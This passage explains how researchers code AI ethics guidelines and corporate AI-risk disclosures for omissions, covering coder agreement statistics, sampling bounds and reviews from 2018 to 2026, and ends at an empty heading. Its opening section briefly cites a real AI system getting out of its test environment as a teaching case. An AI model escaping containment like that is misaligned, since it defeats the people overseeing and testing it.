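The experiment is decent evidence that glancing at the ACM's code has little effect on people's decisions, but it does not show that codes are useless. The groups were small enough that a modest effect could have been missed. Participants reported what they would do, which may differ from what they would do under pressure from a manager. The control group was also told that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code added to a general appeal to ethics. The researchers confirmed that students had opened or spent time on the background pages, but did not track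 the professionals. The experiment also did not test what a code does over years of training, or when a member risks expulsion. In other fields, several experiments found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, while others found no effect.

Knowing about the real scandal seemed to matter more. When the researchers asked students whether they had recognised any news stories, 19 mentioned Volkswagen. None of them would write the software, while 12 of the other 44 would. The students who knew the story may already have cared more about such things, so the story itself may not have changed anyone's mind. Still, a professional body could easily try telling its members about real cases. An account of how a real AI system got out of its test environment, and what its engineers noticed beforehand, might teach members more about loss of control than another principle would.

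## How researchers measure what a statement omits

To show that companies rarely mention loss of control, researchers have to read many documents and count the mentions. They do this through content analysis, in which they code texts by attaching labels such as "mentions privacy" according to written rules, so that they can count and compare the contents. Readers can check a reported mention by looking up the sentence, but a reported omission is only as reliable as the search behind it, because there is no sentence to look up.

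### Choosing documents and writing rules

Researchers first decide which documents to read. For the published version of his review of AI guidelines, Hagendorff followed every link in the first 25 results of searches such as "AI ethics" and "AI guidelines", then found three more documents in a public inventory. He excluded documents more than five years old, most documents about a single country, most company policies and all guidelines on robots. Such choices create some omissions before the analysis begins. Hagendorff warned that a sample without robot guidelines will seem to neglect robotics, and that his selection favoured Western texts in English.

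Researchers then need a codebook, the list of categories and rules that coders apply to each text. Hagendorff's has 22 issues, from privacy to hidden costs such as energy use and badly paid data labelling. A useful codebook also settles borderline cases. If "loss of control" is a category, coders need to know whether "humans should oversee AI" belongs in it, because many statements contain that sentence and few say more about control.

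The codebook also needs a threshold for how much a text must say about a topic to count as mentioning it. Hagendorff required at least one paragraph of explicit discussion, except in documents so short that they consist entirely of brief mentions. In their survey of large companies, Saeri and colleagues counted any acknowledgement of a risk, however short. Both rules are defensible, but researchers using Hagendorff's will record more omissions in the same long document.

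### Whether two coders agree

Two people should then code the same texts separately, because a rule that is clear to its author may not be clear to anyone else. The simplest check is the share of texts on which they agree. For rare topics this is far too generous, since two coders who answered "not mentioned" every time without reading anything would agree perfectly. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

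$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of texts on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each gave the same number of "mentioned" answers but assigned them to texts at random. Kappa is 1 if the coders always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Suppose two coders check 100 statements for loss of control, with these invented results:

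| | Coder B: mentioned | Coder B: not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: mentioned | 6 | 4 |
| Coder A: not mentioned | 4 | 86 |

The two coders agreed on 92 of the 100 statements, so $p_o$ is 0.92. Each answered "mentioned" for 10% of the statements. By chance, both would give that answer for 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and both would answer "not mentioned" for 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so $p_e$ is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56.

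Now suppose they check the same statements for discrimination. Both find it in 46, neither finds it in another 46, and they again disagree about eight, four each way. They still agree on 92%, but kappa is 0.84. The eight disagreements matter much more for loss of control, which both found in only six statements, than for discrimination. Depending on who is right, from 6 to 14 of the invented statements mention loss of control. Severe risks usually get so few mentions that a handful of borderline sentences decides the result.

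A high kappa shows only that the coders apply the rules the same way. If the codebook has no category for a risk, they can agree perfectly and both miss it.

### Checking Hagendorff's finding on existential threats

Hagendorff's 2019 preprint covers 21 documents. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appear in 17 of them (81%). Hagendorff found the lack of any discussion of "a malevolent AGI [artificial general intelligence] or existential threats" the most striking omission, but at least four of the documents do discuss such dangers.

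The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) mentions "catastrophic or existential risks" in Principle 21 and covers self-improving AI and superintelligence in the next two. Each of these principles is a single sentence without explanation, so a rule that counted only issues given at least a paragraph would exclude them. But Hagendorff made an exception for very short texts, and this one has 23 principles in 646 words. He must have applied the exception here, because he counted 12 issues in the document, and hardly any of them get more than a sentence or two.

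OpenAI's 441-word Charter is entirely about AGI. In it, the company worries about a careless race to develop AGI and promises research to make it safe. The words "existential" and "malevolent" never appear, though the company does promise to avoid enabling uses of AGI that "harm humanity". A strict coder could decide that this falls short of an existential threat, but it is much harder to argue that the Charter doesn't discuss danger from AGI.

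The sample also includes a White House report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It describes machines that people can no longer understand or control, which might take charge of critical systems and even cause human extinction. The discussion runs to several paragraphs, so it needs no exception. The 2016 draft of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* has a whole chapter on the safety of AGI and superintelligence.

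Here is how the four documents fare under different thresholds for discussing danger from AGI or existential threats:

| Document | Any mention | At least a paragraph | Hagendorff's rule, with its exception for short texts | Treats the danger as a reason to act now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2017 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| National Science and Technology Council, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |
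| IEEE, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The threshold changes which documents count, but every column has at least one. Half of the claim might hold if "malevolent" is read strictly, since these texts mostly discuss AI that does harm without ill will. But the claim also covers existential threats, which the Asilomar principles explicitly mention.

The most likely reason for the mistake is that none of Hagendorff's 22 issues covers AGI or existential threats. He made the claim alongside his table, but nothing in the table could have confirmed or contradicted it. He also reports no second coder and no agreement figure. A second coder checking the Charter for "AGI" would have noticed the problem within a line or two.

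In the version published in 2020, Hagendorff added one document, a 2019 report by the research institute AI Now, and dropped the sentence about existential threats. He still wrote that AGI "is not discussed in the guidelines", which is even harder to reconcile with the Charter. The counts for privacy and fairness each rose to 18 of 22 documents, while accountability stayed at 17. The extra report also doubled the number of documents that discuss hidden costs, from one to two, which shows how much one document can change the count of a rare topic in a sample this small.

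The counts for common topics don't depend on the claim about AGI, and nothing here casts doubt on them. The sample shows only that at least 4 of the 21 documents in the preprint (19%) discuss severe risks in some form. The other 17 need recoding.

### Four ways to misread a count

Longer documents tend to name more issues. In Hagendorff's published table, the eight documents under 1,500 words cover 7.5 issues on average, and the nine over 10,000 words cover 12. The first edition of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* is the longest, at 108,092 words, and covers the most issues, at 18. So a 400-word company page that omits concentration of power may do so only because it is short. But dividing the number of issues by word count overcorrects. Microsoft's 75-word list of principles covers an issue every 12.5 words and *Ethically Aligned Design* covers one every 6,000, so Microsoft's list would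 rank as more thorough even though it covers only six issues. Comparing documents of similar length and purpose is safer.

Broad categories hide differences between statements. Hagendorff uses one row for "safety, cybersecurity", in which Microsoft's bare keyword gets the same mark as OpenAI's commitment to make AGI safe. Grouping statements by issuer can also mislead. He reports that industry guidelines cover 9.1 issues on average and scientific ones 10.8, but he counts both versions of IEEE's text as industry guidelines. IEEE is a professional body, and its two very long volumes raise the industry average from 6.8 to 9.1, which makes companies and their associations look much more thorough than they are.

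A statement may also mention a risk only to dismiss it. After describing human extinction, the National Science and Technology Council concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should adopt almost the same policies whether or not the fears are justified: deal with today's security, privacy and safety problems, and fund research on the longer term. A coder who records only whether existential risk is mentioned would group this considered position with the Asilomar principles, along with the BCS letter that begins by denying that AI is an existential threat. The codebook needs a separate entry for the issuer's stance. Saeri and colleagues avoid the problem by counting a risk only if the company recognises it.

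Finally, a risk missing from one statement may appear in another document by the same issuer. Saeri and colleagues credit Google with acknowledging misalignment, quoting its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024. A researcher who read only Google's principles would have recorded an omission. Whether to code documents or issuers depends on the question. A researcher studying what customers learn from the principles should code only those, but one asking whether the company has ever publicly admitted the risk has to read everything it publishes, or at least say which kinds of document were left out.

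### Letting a language model do the coding

Reading everything is slow, so researchers now often use a language model for the first pass. Saeri and colleagues searched company documents for 165 terms and extracted the text around each match, which gave them 7,085 passages. GPT-5.2 then coded every passage in two stages, first for whether it acknowledged any AI risk and, if so, for which of the 24 risks on their list. The researchers also required it to supply the words that supported each label.

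People independently coded a random sample of 500 passages to check the model's coding. Kappa, a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and each person on whether a passage acknowledged any risk, and from 0.43 to 0.72 between pairs of people.

A passage can have several labels at the second stage, so the researchers measured agreement between coders with Jaccard similarity, the number of labels both coders chose divided by the number either chose. If one coder picks discrimination and privacy and the other picks discrimination and fraud, they share one label out of three and score 0.33. The average scores were 0.51 to 0.76 between the model and a person, and 0.48 to 0.64 between people. A person then reviewed the model's labels and made the final decision for each company and risk.

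The model therefore agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with each other, which is only somewhat reassuring when people disagree this much. The same kind of check can also show that a codebook doesn't work. When Saeri and colleagues tried to sort the measures that companies take against AI risks, agreement between model and person on the specific measure was only 0.25 to 0.48, and people agreed with each other no better. The researchers blamed a draft list of categories and vague company reports, and published only whether a company described any measure at all.

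This check is weak for studying omissions. So few passages concern misalignment that a random sample of 500 would contain hardly any, so good average agreement is weak evidence that the model recognises that risk. The final reviewer worked from the model's labels, which catches false alarms better than misses. Misses matter more here than in most research, where the two errors are about equally bad, because a miss counts a real mention as an omission. Researchers could test for misses by mixing known passages about loss of control in with the others and counting how many the model finds.

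### What a zero proves

None of the 100 companies that Saeri and colleagues drew at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000 by market value acknowledged concentration of power. This does not prove that none of the 900 companies in that range did. If a share $p$ of them acknowledged it, the chance of drawing 100 that did not would be about

$$(1 - p)^{100}$$

If the true share $p$ were 1%, the chance of finding zero cases in a random sample of 100 would be 37%, so a zero would not be surprising. If $p$ were 3%, the chance would be just under 5%, the conventional threshold below which statisticians stop attributing a result to chance. The rule of three is a shortcut to the same answer. After zero cases in a random sample of $n$, the upper bound on the true share, at 95% confidence, is about $3/n$, which here is 3%.

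Saeri and colleagues wanted a figure for the largest 1,000 companies. They had examined all of the top 100 and found no acknowledgement there either, so that tenth adds nothing. The other 900 companies make up 0.9 of the total, and 0.9 × 3% is 2.7%, which matches the upper limit they report. As many as 27 of the 1,000 companies could have acknowledged concentration of power without making this zero very surprising. (The exact limit is slightly lower, because the sample took in a ninth of the 900.)

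The upper bound accounts only for sampling error. If, hypothetically, the search and coding together caught only half of the real mentions, the bound would double to 5.4%. Concentration of power would still be a rare subject, so this particular result can hold even if the search was fairly careless.

The result doesn't apply to companies outside the ranking, which includes only publicly traded companies. The sample therefore excluded OpenAI and its 2018 promise about concentrated power. The rule of three also requires a random sample. It would give an upper bound of 14% for Hagendorff's 21 documents, but that bound would be invalid because he chose the documents for their prominence.

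### When an omission is a gap

No company in the sample acknowledged risks to the welfare of AI systems either. Many people who would object to silence about concentrated power would not object to this omission. The two counts are identical, so anyone who calls one omission a gap and the other reasonable is relying on a standard for what the documents ought to contain.

Expert judgement is one such yardstick. Saeri and colleagues compared companies' statements with the ratings of 272 specialists in AI risk. Experts can assess dangers that have never happened, but the result depends on who counts as an expert, and people who study AI risk may be more worried about it than most. If organisations carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as over a million deaths, between 2025 and 2030. By that standard almost any omission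 is serious, so the experts' ranking of the risks is more useful than the absolute figures. The ranking can't show how serious it is to omit AI welfare, which the researchers left out because of problems with the data.

Recorded incidents are harder to dispute as a standard for judging omissions. A company that sells hiring software and never mentions discrimination has ignored harm that has already happened. But this standard favours risks that are frequent and easy to see. Concentration of power, for example, builds up over years and may never produce an event that anyone would report. Saeri and colleagues add that AI changes too quickly for past incidents to predict future harm well.

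The fairest way to judge a single document is probably by its issuer's role. By that standard, a bank can leave out dangerous capabilities, but a company that trains frontier models can't. That seems right, though the standard can be too lenient if deployers use it to avoid questioning their suppliers.

Hagendorff's two versions show how much the findings depend on the standard used to judge omissions. In 2019 he treated the absence of AGI and existential threats as the most striking omission. In 2020 he listed AGI among the omissions that "can be justified", because the technology was "purely speculative", and reserved his criticism for the omission of subjects such as political abuse and hidden environmental costs. He had added only one document in between, so the difference came mainly from his standard. He also conceded that a significant part of the AI community thought AGI likely, and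 on that view the omission would be a gap again. Researchers can guard against such shifts by stating their standard before they count omissions.

An issuer can more easily dispute experts, incident records and other people's views of its role than something it has published itself. Google has published a framework for addressing the risk of AI undermining human control, so it can hardly defend leaving that risk out of its principles by calling it too speculative. It can still argue that the risk doesn't belong in the principles.

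## What reviews of AI principles found from 2018 to 2024

Researchers published at least nine reviews of AI principles between 2018 and 2024, and people still cite them to show what companies leave out. Most of the texts they reviewed date from 2017 to 2019, before ChatGPT and before any developer had a frontier safety framework. The reviews are therefore good historical evidence of what organisations worried about when AI ethics was new, and of the subjects that hardly anyone raised.

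### The principles that most texts shared

Jobin and colleagues had two people code their 84 documents independently. The team drew eleven principles from the texts instead of starting with a list. Five of these appeared in more than half of the documents: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence (avoiding harm, 60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). No principle appeared in all 84.

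*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard University, found more agreement. It selected 36 prominent documents and grouped their principles into eight broad themes. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2024), by Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, summarises the results as background to its own, much larger review.

| Subject | Jobin and colleagues, 84 texts | Fjeld and colleagues, 36 texts |
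|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 81% | 100% |
| Transparency | 87% | 94% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% |
| Responsibility or accountability | 71% | 97% for accountability |
| Avoiding harm; safety and security | 71% | 81% |
| Human control | Not counted separately | 69% |

The two figures for privacy differ widely, probably because of the samples. Jobin and colleagues included texts on a single subject, where privacy was less likely to come up, such as a World Economic Forum paper on discrimination in machine learning. Fjeld and colleagues left out documents about one application of AI, such as facial recognition. Their themes were also broad, so a text counted if it included any one of several related principles. Franzke (2022), in *An exploratory qualitative analysis of AI ethics guidelines*, read 70 guidelines from 2017 to 2020 and again found privacy among the three most frequent values, with transparency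 and security.

Jobin and colleagues found that 60 of 84 documents promise to avoid harm, but the harms they mention are mainly discrimination, violation of privacy and bodily injury. The review cites six texts for deliberate misuse such as cyberwarfare and hacking, and one, almost certainly OpenAI's charter, for reducing the concentration of power. These citations are examples and not a full count, so other texts may also have raised concentration of power. Still, the number of documents that promise to avoid harm is a poor measure of how many address severe risks.

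### What "human control" meant

Fjeld and colleagues found the theme of human control in 25 of their 36 documents (69%). They used the theme for principles that keep important decisions open to human review. It covers a person's review of an automated decision, the option to refuse such a decision, and general statements that people should stay in charge. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many issuers worried about losing control of AI.

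Suppose a bank's software turns down a loan, the customer asks for human review, and an employee reverses the decision. The software does nothing to prevent this, whereas loss of control concerns systems that people can't correct or stop. A right to human review also doesn't help when nobody knows the system has acted.

The two subjects overlap. A bank that employs people who understand its software, and lets them overrule it, has a better chance of noticing when the software goes wrong. Some of the general statements about human control may have concerned systems that resist their operators. But the 69% counts those statements together with ones about loan appeals, so it isn't an estimate of how many texts dealt with loss of control.

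"Alignment" can mislead in the same way. Corrêa and colleagues note that issuers often used their category "Human-Centeredness/Alignment" as a "catch-all" for things people value, such as freedom, privacy and non-discrimination. A company could fall into this category by promising to respect its users' privacy, without having considered that an AI system might pursue goals of its own.

### Fewer topics in company texts

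Most reviewers looked for consensus, which tends to hide what particular issuers leave out. Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, looked for differences instead. They collected 112 documents from January 2016 to July 2019 and checked each for 25 topics. A topic scored 0 if it was absent and 1 if the issuer mentioned it only in passing. It scored 2 if it had its own section or principle, or if the issuer did at least two of three things: define it, explain its importance, and say what to do about it. A one-page code could therefore score 2 on a topic with one clear sentence.

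Daniel Schiff coded every document, and one of three colleagues coded each one again. The team spent more than 40 hours settling disagreements, which is more care than most of the other reviewers report.

| | Private | Non-governmental | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 26 | 32 | 54 |
| Average length in pages | 14 | 46 | 39 |
| Average number of topics covered, out of 25 | 12 | 15.5 | 16.6 |
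| Average score across all 25 topics | 0.76 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

The private texts, which come mostly from companies, had a lower average score mainly because they covered fewer topics. When Schiff and colleagues left out the topics that a document didn't mention, all three groups averaged between about 1.5 and 1.6, so companies went into roughly as much depth as the other groups on the topics they chose.

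Length probably explains part of the gap, since the non-governmental texts were more than three times as long as the private ones. It can't explain all the differences, because public bodies wrote shorter texts than non-governmental organisations and still covered slightly more topics. Schiff and colleagues did not compare documents of similar length, so their averages don't show how many of the missing topics a company would have added in a longer text. They argue that choosing to write 14 pages is itself meaningful. That is a fair point about a company with a large policy staff, though readers may also be more likely to finish a short text.

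The non-governmental group mixes professional bodies with universities and campaigners, because the researchers found that they could not reliably sort issuers more finely.

The groups also had different priorities. Public bodies wrote much more about unemployment and economic growth. Non-governmental issuers paid more attention than companies to accountability, misinformation and hostile use of AI. Companies ranked trust and social responsibility relatively high, along with issues that engineers can work on, such as bias and transparency.

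AGI and existential threats, counted as one topic, were among the six least covered topics in the whole sample, so companies were not alone in neglecting them. Most of the texts that raised the topic described the danger as uncertain or unrealistic and said it should not be a current priority.

That finding may partly reflect the sample. Nearly half of the documents came from public bodies, and the US government's 2016 report took much the same view. Schiff and colleagues also kept only the latest version of each document. Under that rule, the 2019 edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* would replace the drafts, which would exclude the drafts' chapter on the safety of AGI.

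Rudschies, Schneider and Simon, in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, made a similar comparison with 40 guidelines from 2016 to 2019. They read every text twice and identified 49 principles. "Expert" issuers here include professional bodies and research groups. Converted from percentages to numbers of texts, some of the results are:

| Principle | Public, 14 texts | Expert, 14 texts | Private, 12 texts |
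|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 12 | 13 | 10 |
| Non-discrimination and fairness | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| Safety and security | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| Accountability | 11 | 12 | 7 |
| Explainability | 13 | 12 | 6 |
| Sustainability | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Democracy and the rule of law | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Being able to contest a decision | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Freedom | 10 | 9 | 0 |

Company texts included privacy and fairness almost as often as the other texts did, but included democracy and the right to contest a decision far less often. The count of zero for freedom slightly understates companies' support for it, because five of their texts endorsed human rights in general, which include freedom. Rudschies and colleagues ask why companies then named privacy separately but not freedom. One difference they noticed is that companies favoured principles already backed by a technical solution or a law.

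Which principles count as "core" can depend on whose texts a review includes. Freedom appeared in 19 of the 40 texts, just under half, so a researcher who required a majority would leave it off the list. None of the 12 company texts mentioned it, and without them it would have appeared in 19 of 28, or 68%. Companies can therefore keep a principle out of the apparent consensus by not mentioning it. A regulator who later relied on that consensus would repeat the omission without knowing where it came from.

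### Early warnings about safety and future systems

In an early review, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) compared 27 sets of principles, ten of them from industry. They wrote that safety was central to governing AI but that many AI companies "have not taken this seriously". They also reported that most of the principles did not cover AGI or superintelligence, and called for long-term planning to prepare for the risks.

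Zeng and colleagues searched for keywords on ten topics. They used a language tool trained on news articles to find words of similar meaning, and cut each list at the first word that was clearly off the subject. They counted a topic as present after a single match. The AGI topic started from only three terms, "AGI" and two spellings of "superintelligence", so the search could have missed a warning about machines that nobody can switch off. The researchers also noted that some keywords were ambiguous. "Race" might mean an arms race or a person's ethnicity, and "self-improvement" might refer to a danger in an AI system or a virtue in an AI researcher.

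Zeng and colleagues' finding on AGI is believable despite their narrow search, because later reviewers found the same thing by reading the texts. Their complaint about companies and safety has less support, and reads more like their own judgement than a result of the count. The keywords for safety included "test" and "verification", so a company could score by promising to test its software. In comparing companies with other issuers, they said companies wrote less about security and privacy, but did not say the same of safety.

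They also grouped the Information Technology Industry Council, which lobbies for technology companies, with universities and non-profit organisations. This made any comparison between companies and everyone else slightly less clear.

One company in the sample had considered advanced AI and dismissed it. In its 2017 principles, IBM wrote that its cognitive systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency". Whether that prediction has held up depends on what IBM meant by "independent agency", but companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks.

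Corrêa and colleagues later gathered 200 documents from 37 countries, partly from an online collection that Zeng's team had built. Ten researchers shared the first reading. One member of the team then went through all 200 again and placed each in one of three groups, according to the problems that mainly concerned its issuer:

- Short-term problems (47%) come from AI that already exists, such as discrimination, opaque decisions and loss of privacy.
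- Long-term problems (2%) might come from future systems, such as misaligned AGI or AI that threatens human existence.
- The mixed group (52%) covers short-term problems together with the longer-term effects of today's AI, such as autonomous weapons, lost jobs, environmental damage, existential risks and the need to update schools.

Corrêa and colleagues conclude that issuers paid little attention to long-term impacts, and give a more exact figure of 1.5%, or three documents. This is misleading because the figure excludes documents that discussed both current and future dangers, which went into a mixed group. The mixed group doesn't measure concern about severe risks either, since a document could be placed there for recommending new school courses. The number of documents that seriously discuss existential risk could be anywhere from 3 to about 107.

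The figures for each type of issuer are more useful, but they need interpreting. Corrêa and colleagues write that academic institutions (66%) and non-profit organisations (33%) think more about the long term. If 66% of the 25 or so academic texts were long-term, there would be about 16 such texts, but the review found only three across all issuers. The percentages must therefore be shares of those three texts. Two came from academic institutions, one from a non-profit organisation, and none from a company.

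By the same reading, companies wrote 33% of the short-term texts, or about 31. So about 65% of the sample's 48 company texts dealt mainly with short-term problems, compared with 47% of the whole sample. At most about 17 company texts gave real weight to longer-term problems, and many of those may have been about jobs or the environment. These are estimates from rounded percentages, but they are probably the best evidence in the early reviews that companies looked less far ahead than other issuers did.

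Researchers writing about AI itself, rather than about AI principles, had a longer list of worries. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) surveys research published up to January 2023. Its ten problems include giving AI systems goals that match human goals and coping with geopolitical disruption. It also explains how power could become concentrated. Training a large model costs a great deal, while each use costs very little, so a few well-funded organisations could come to dominate AI and shut out newcomers. The ten problems come from a programme funded by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt, which suggests that people with ties to the industry were also thinking about these risks.

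### Business practices, work and the environment

Besides severe risks, the guidelines largely left out the conduct of AI businesses. *The Ethics of AI Business Practices* (Attard-Frost, 2022) reviewed 47 guidelines and found that they concentrated on whether algorithms make decisions in a fair, accountable, sustainable and transparent way. They had far less on whether the businesses behind the algorithms act that way. An employer might learn from such a guideline to check a hiring tool for bias, but probably not to ask what the supplier keeps secret or whether it exaggerated what the tool can do.

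This gap extends to the severe risks, because competitive races between developers and the concentration of power both come from how companies behave. Hagendorff also found that only one text in his sample, the Montréal Declaration, dealt with democratic control of AI.

AI principles gave uneven attention to jobs. Jobin and colleagues found that only six of 84 documents mentioned solidarity, mostly in connection with jobs. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the great majority of texts that expressed concern about workers recommended retraining them. Retraining helps a clerk who can become a programmer, but it offers little to someone near retirement, and it works only if the new job does not also disappear. Governments wrote about unemployment far more than companies did. Some companies also expressed concern about it, but Schiff and colleagues suggest that they may have considered it the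 government's responsibility to solve.

Jobin and colleagues found that 14 of their 84 documents (17%) mentioned sustainability, and pointed out that AI needs a lot of computing and therefore a lot of energy. Rudschies and colleagues found it in two of 12 company texts, one of which mentioned only sustainable social development. Fjeld and colleagues reported that people often asked them why the environment was not more prominent in their results, and answered that they had not found enough about it to make it a theme.

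Their answer shows how a review can omit a rare subject without its readers knowing. Researchers build their categories from what issuers wrote, so a subject that most issuers leave out may get no category. The same can happen to loss of control. Schiff and colleagues avoided this by including AGI and existential threats among their 25 topics, however few texts mentioned them.

Besides AGI, the least covered topics in Schiff and colleagues' sample concerned personal and social life: cultural sensitivity, psychological effects, misinformation, relations between people, and relationships between people and robots. The last was rare partly because the sample left out texts mainly about robots, but the other gaps are harder to excuse. By 2026 the Partnership on AI was citing AI therapists that worked without safeguards, so psychological harm had become a problem with actual products.

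These other gaps matter to anyone trying to explain the neglect of severe risks. In 2018, a company could call superintelligence speculative, but it could hardly say the same of its own electricity use. Doubt about the distant future may therefore explain some omissions, but the others must have a different cause.

### The same texts, read several times

Nearly all the reviews found that fairness, privacy and transparency were common principles. Those that compared issuers found that companies covered fewer subjects than governments or non-governmental organisations. No review found loss of control, or anything close to it, among the leading concerns.

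These reviews often covered the same documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Of the 27 texts that Zeng and colleagues compared, 21 are also on Jobin and colleagues' list. Schiff and colleagues checked that list for documents they had missed. If the early collectors overlooked a kind of text, such as principles that existed only in a language they couldn't read, later reviewers were likely to overlook it too. A finding repeated in several reviews is still better supported than a finding from one, because different people did the coding, but the reviews are not independent samples.

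Nor did most of the researchers have a category that could have measured concern about loss of control:

| Review | Newest texts | Closest category to loss of control | What else falls into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 2018 | AGI and superintelligence | Any use of the words, whatever the attitude |
| Jobin and colleagues | April 2019 | Avoiding harm | Discrimination, privacy, injury |
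| Fjeld and colleagues | 2019 | Human control | Review of automated decisions |
| Schiff and colleagues | July 2019 | AGI and existential threats | Texts that call the danger unrealistic |
| Rudschies and colleagues | 2019 | Human control | Probably ordinary oversight |
| Corrêa and colleagues | Mostly 2017 to 2019 | Long-term problems | AI that might be sentient |

The age of the documents is a bigger problem. *Worldwide AI Ethics* is dated February 2024, but 64.5% of the documents it reviews came out between 2017 and 2019, and 30.5% in 2018 alone. Most of its evidence was therefore about five years old when it was published.

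AI changed a great deal between 2018 and 2024. Leech and colleagues wrote that most systems could not follow long plans or keep information from one session to the next, and warned that many of their own statements about AI's limits could be wrong within a year or two. Systems in 2018 were even more limited, which made some omissions from principles issued that year easier to defend.

Issuers have also revised their principles, and the new versions don't always add material. Jobin and colleagues' sample includes Google's 2018 principles, which Google has since replaced, so anyone who cites the study's counts as evidence of what companies promise today is relying partly on an outdated document.

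## Which AI risks large companies acknowledged in 2026

The best evidence of what companies say now is the survey that Saeri and colleagues published in October 2026, which covers much more than principles. It draws on 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random sample of 100 from the next 900. A single mention of a risk was enough to count as acknowledging it.

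Thirty-two of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risks, and the average across the 100 was 2.9 risks out of 24. An estimated 62% of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledged none (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%).

The table compares the results for the largest 100 companies with the judgement of 272 specialists. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), these specialists estimated how likely each risk was to cause severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments added no new safeguards.

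| Risk | Companies that acknowledged it, of the largest 100 | Experts' estimate of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41 | 39% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35 | 50% |
| Fraud and scams | 29 | 36% |
| Loss of privacy | 26 | 44% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25 | 37% |
| Lack of transparency | 19 | 32% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 18 | 36% |
| False information | 16 | 52% |
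| Environmental harm | 16 | 40% |
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 15 | 44% |
| Disinformation and influence | 12 | 48% |
| Toxic content | 9 | 29% |
| Governance failure | 7 | 48% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6 | 35% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 4 | 35% |
| Loss of human agency | 4 | 36% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4 | 54% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3 | 47% |
| Misalignment | 2 | 39% |
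| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 1 | 34% |
| Competitive races | 0 | 53% |
| Loss of a shared reality | 0 | 45% |
| Concentration of power | 0 | 50% |
| AI welfare | 0 | No estimate |

The first five risks make up just over half of all acknowledgements. Some of the risk names make companies sound more public-spirited than they were. Saeri and colleagues give five example passages for "devaluation of human creativity". Only one, from the Japanese trading company Itochu, is about people losing income, in this case performers whose voices AI imitates. In the other four, Disney, L'Oréal, Apple and Qualcomm wrote about copyright and other intellectual property, including the risk that they might infringe others' rights or fail to protect their own. Under privacy, the investment company Blackstone worried that confidential information typed into an AI tool might reach its competitors.

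Of the 200 companies sampled, only Wolters Kluwer, a Dutch publisher of professional information, acknowledged the risk of competitive races. It warned that "some vendors may be tempted to cut corners" to stay competitive. None of the companies that build general-purpose models said this about themselves or their rivals.

### Whether companies mention the most severe risks

If companies wrote most about the gravest dangers, the two columns of the table would put the risks in roughly the same order. Saeri and colleagues tested this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated:

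$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of risks (23, excluding AI welfare), and $d$ is the difference between a risk's two ranks. Competitive races, for example, rank second for severity but tie for last in acknowledgement, with an average rank of 22. The difference is 20, which adds 20², or 400, to the sum. The squared differences total 2,352, so the correlation is 1 − 14,112/12,144, or −0.16.

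The 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.54 to 0.28, so companies may have a moderate tendency to acknowledge less severe risks, a weak tendency to acknowledge more severe ones, or neither. Companies therefore don't seem more likely to mention a risk because it is severe, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that they avoid mentioning the worst risks. When the experts assumed that organisations would make sensible, affordable efforts to reduce the risks, the correlation was −0.26, and its interval again included zero.

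The experts' estimates also lie close together, from 29% to 54%, so small differences in rank mean little. The experts thought discrimination and misalignment were almost equally likely to cause severe harm by 2030 (39.4% and 39.3%), yet 41 companies acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged misalignment. Severity can't explain that difference. But the estimates also weaken the case for calling misalignment the gravest omission, because 13 of the 23 risks ranked above it. Its low rank may partly reflect the 2030 deadline, and may also reflect an overlap with the top-ranked risk, dangerous capabilities, which includes AI that deceives people or copies itself.

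Companies were somewhat more likely to acknowledge a risk if experts considered their industry more vulnerable to it. Each extra point on the experts' five-point vulnerability scale went with a rise of 7.4 percentage points in the chance that a company acknowledged the risk. But the ratings are too coarse to show whether companies focus on the problems particular to their industry. The experts considered the information sector, which includes software, telecoms and media companies, extremely vulnerable to 22 of the 23 risks, and finance to 17. For manufacturing, the only such risk was environmental harm. More than nine in ten of the "extremely vulnerable" cases come from 39 companies in information and finance, so the result may mostly mean that those companies write more about AI than oil producers and food manufacturers do.

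### Thirteen developers and misalignment

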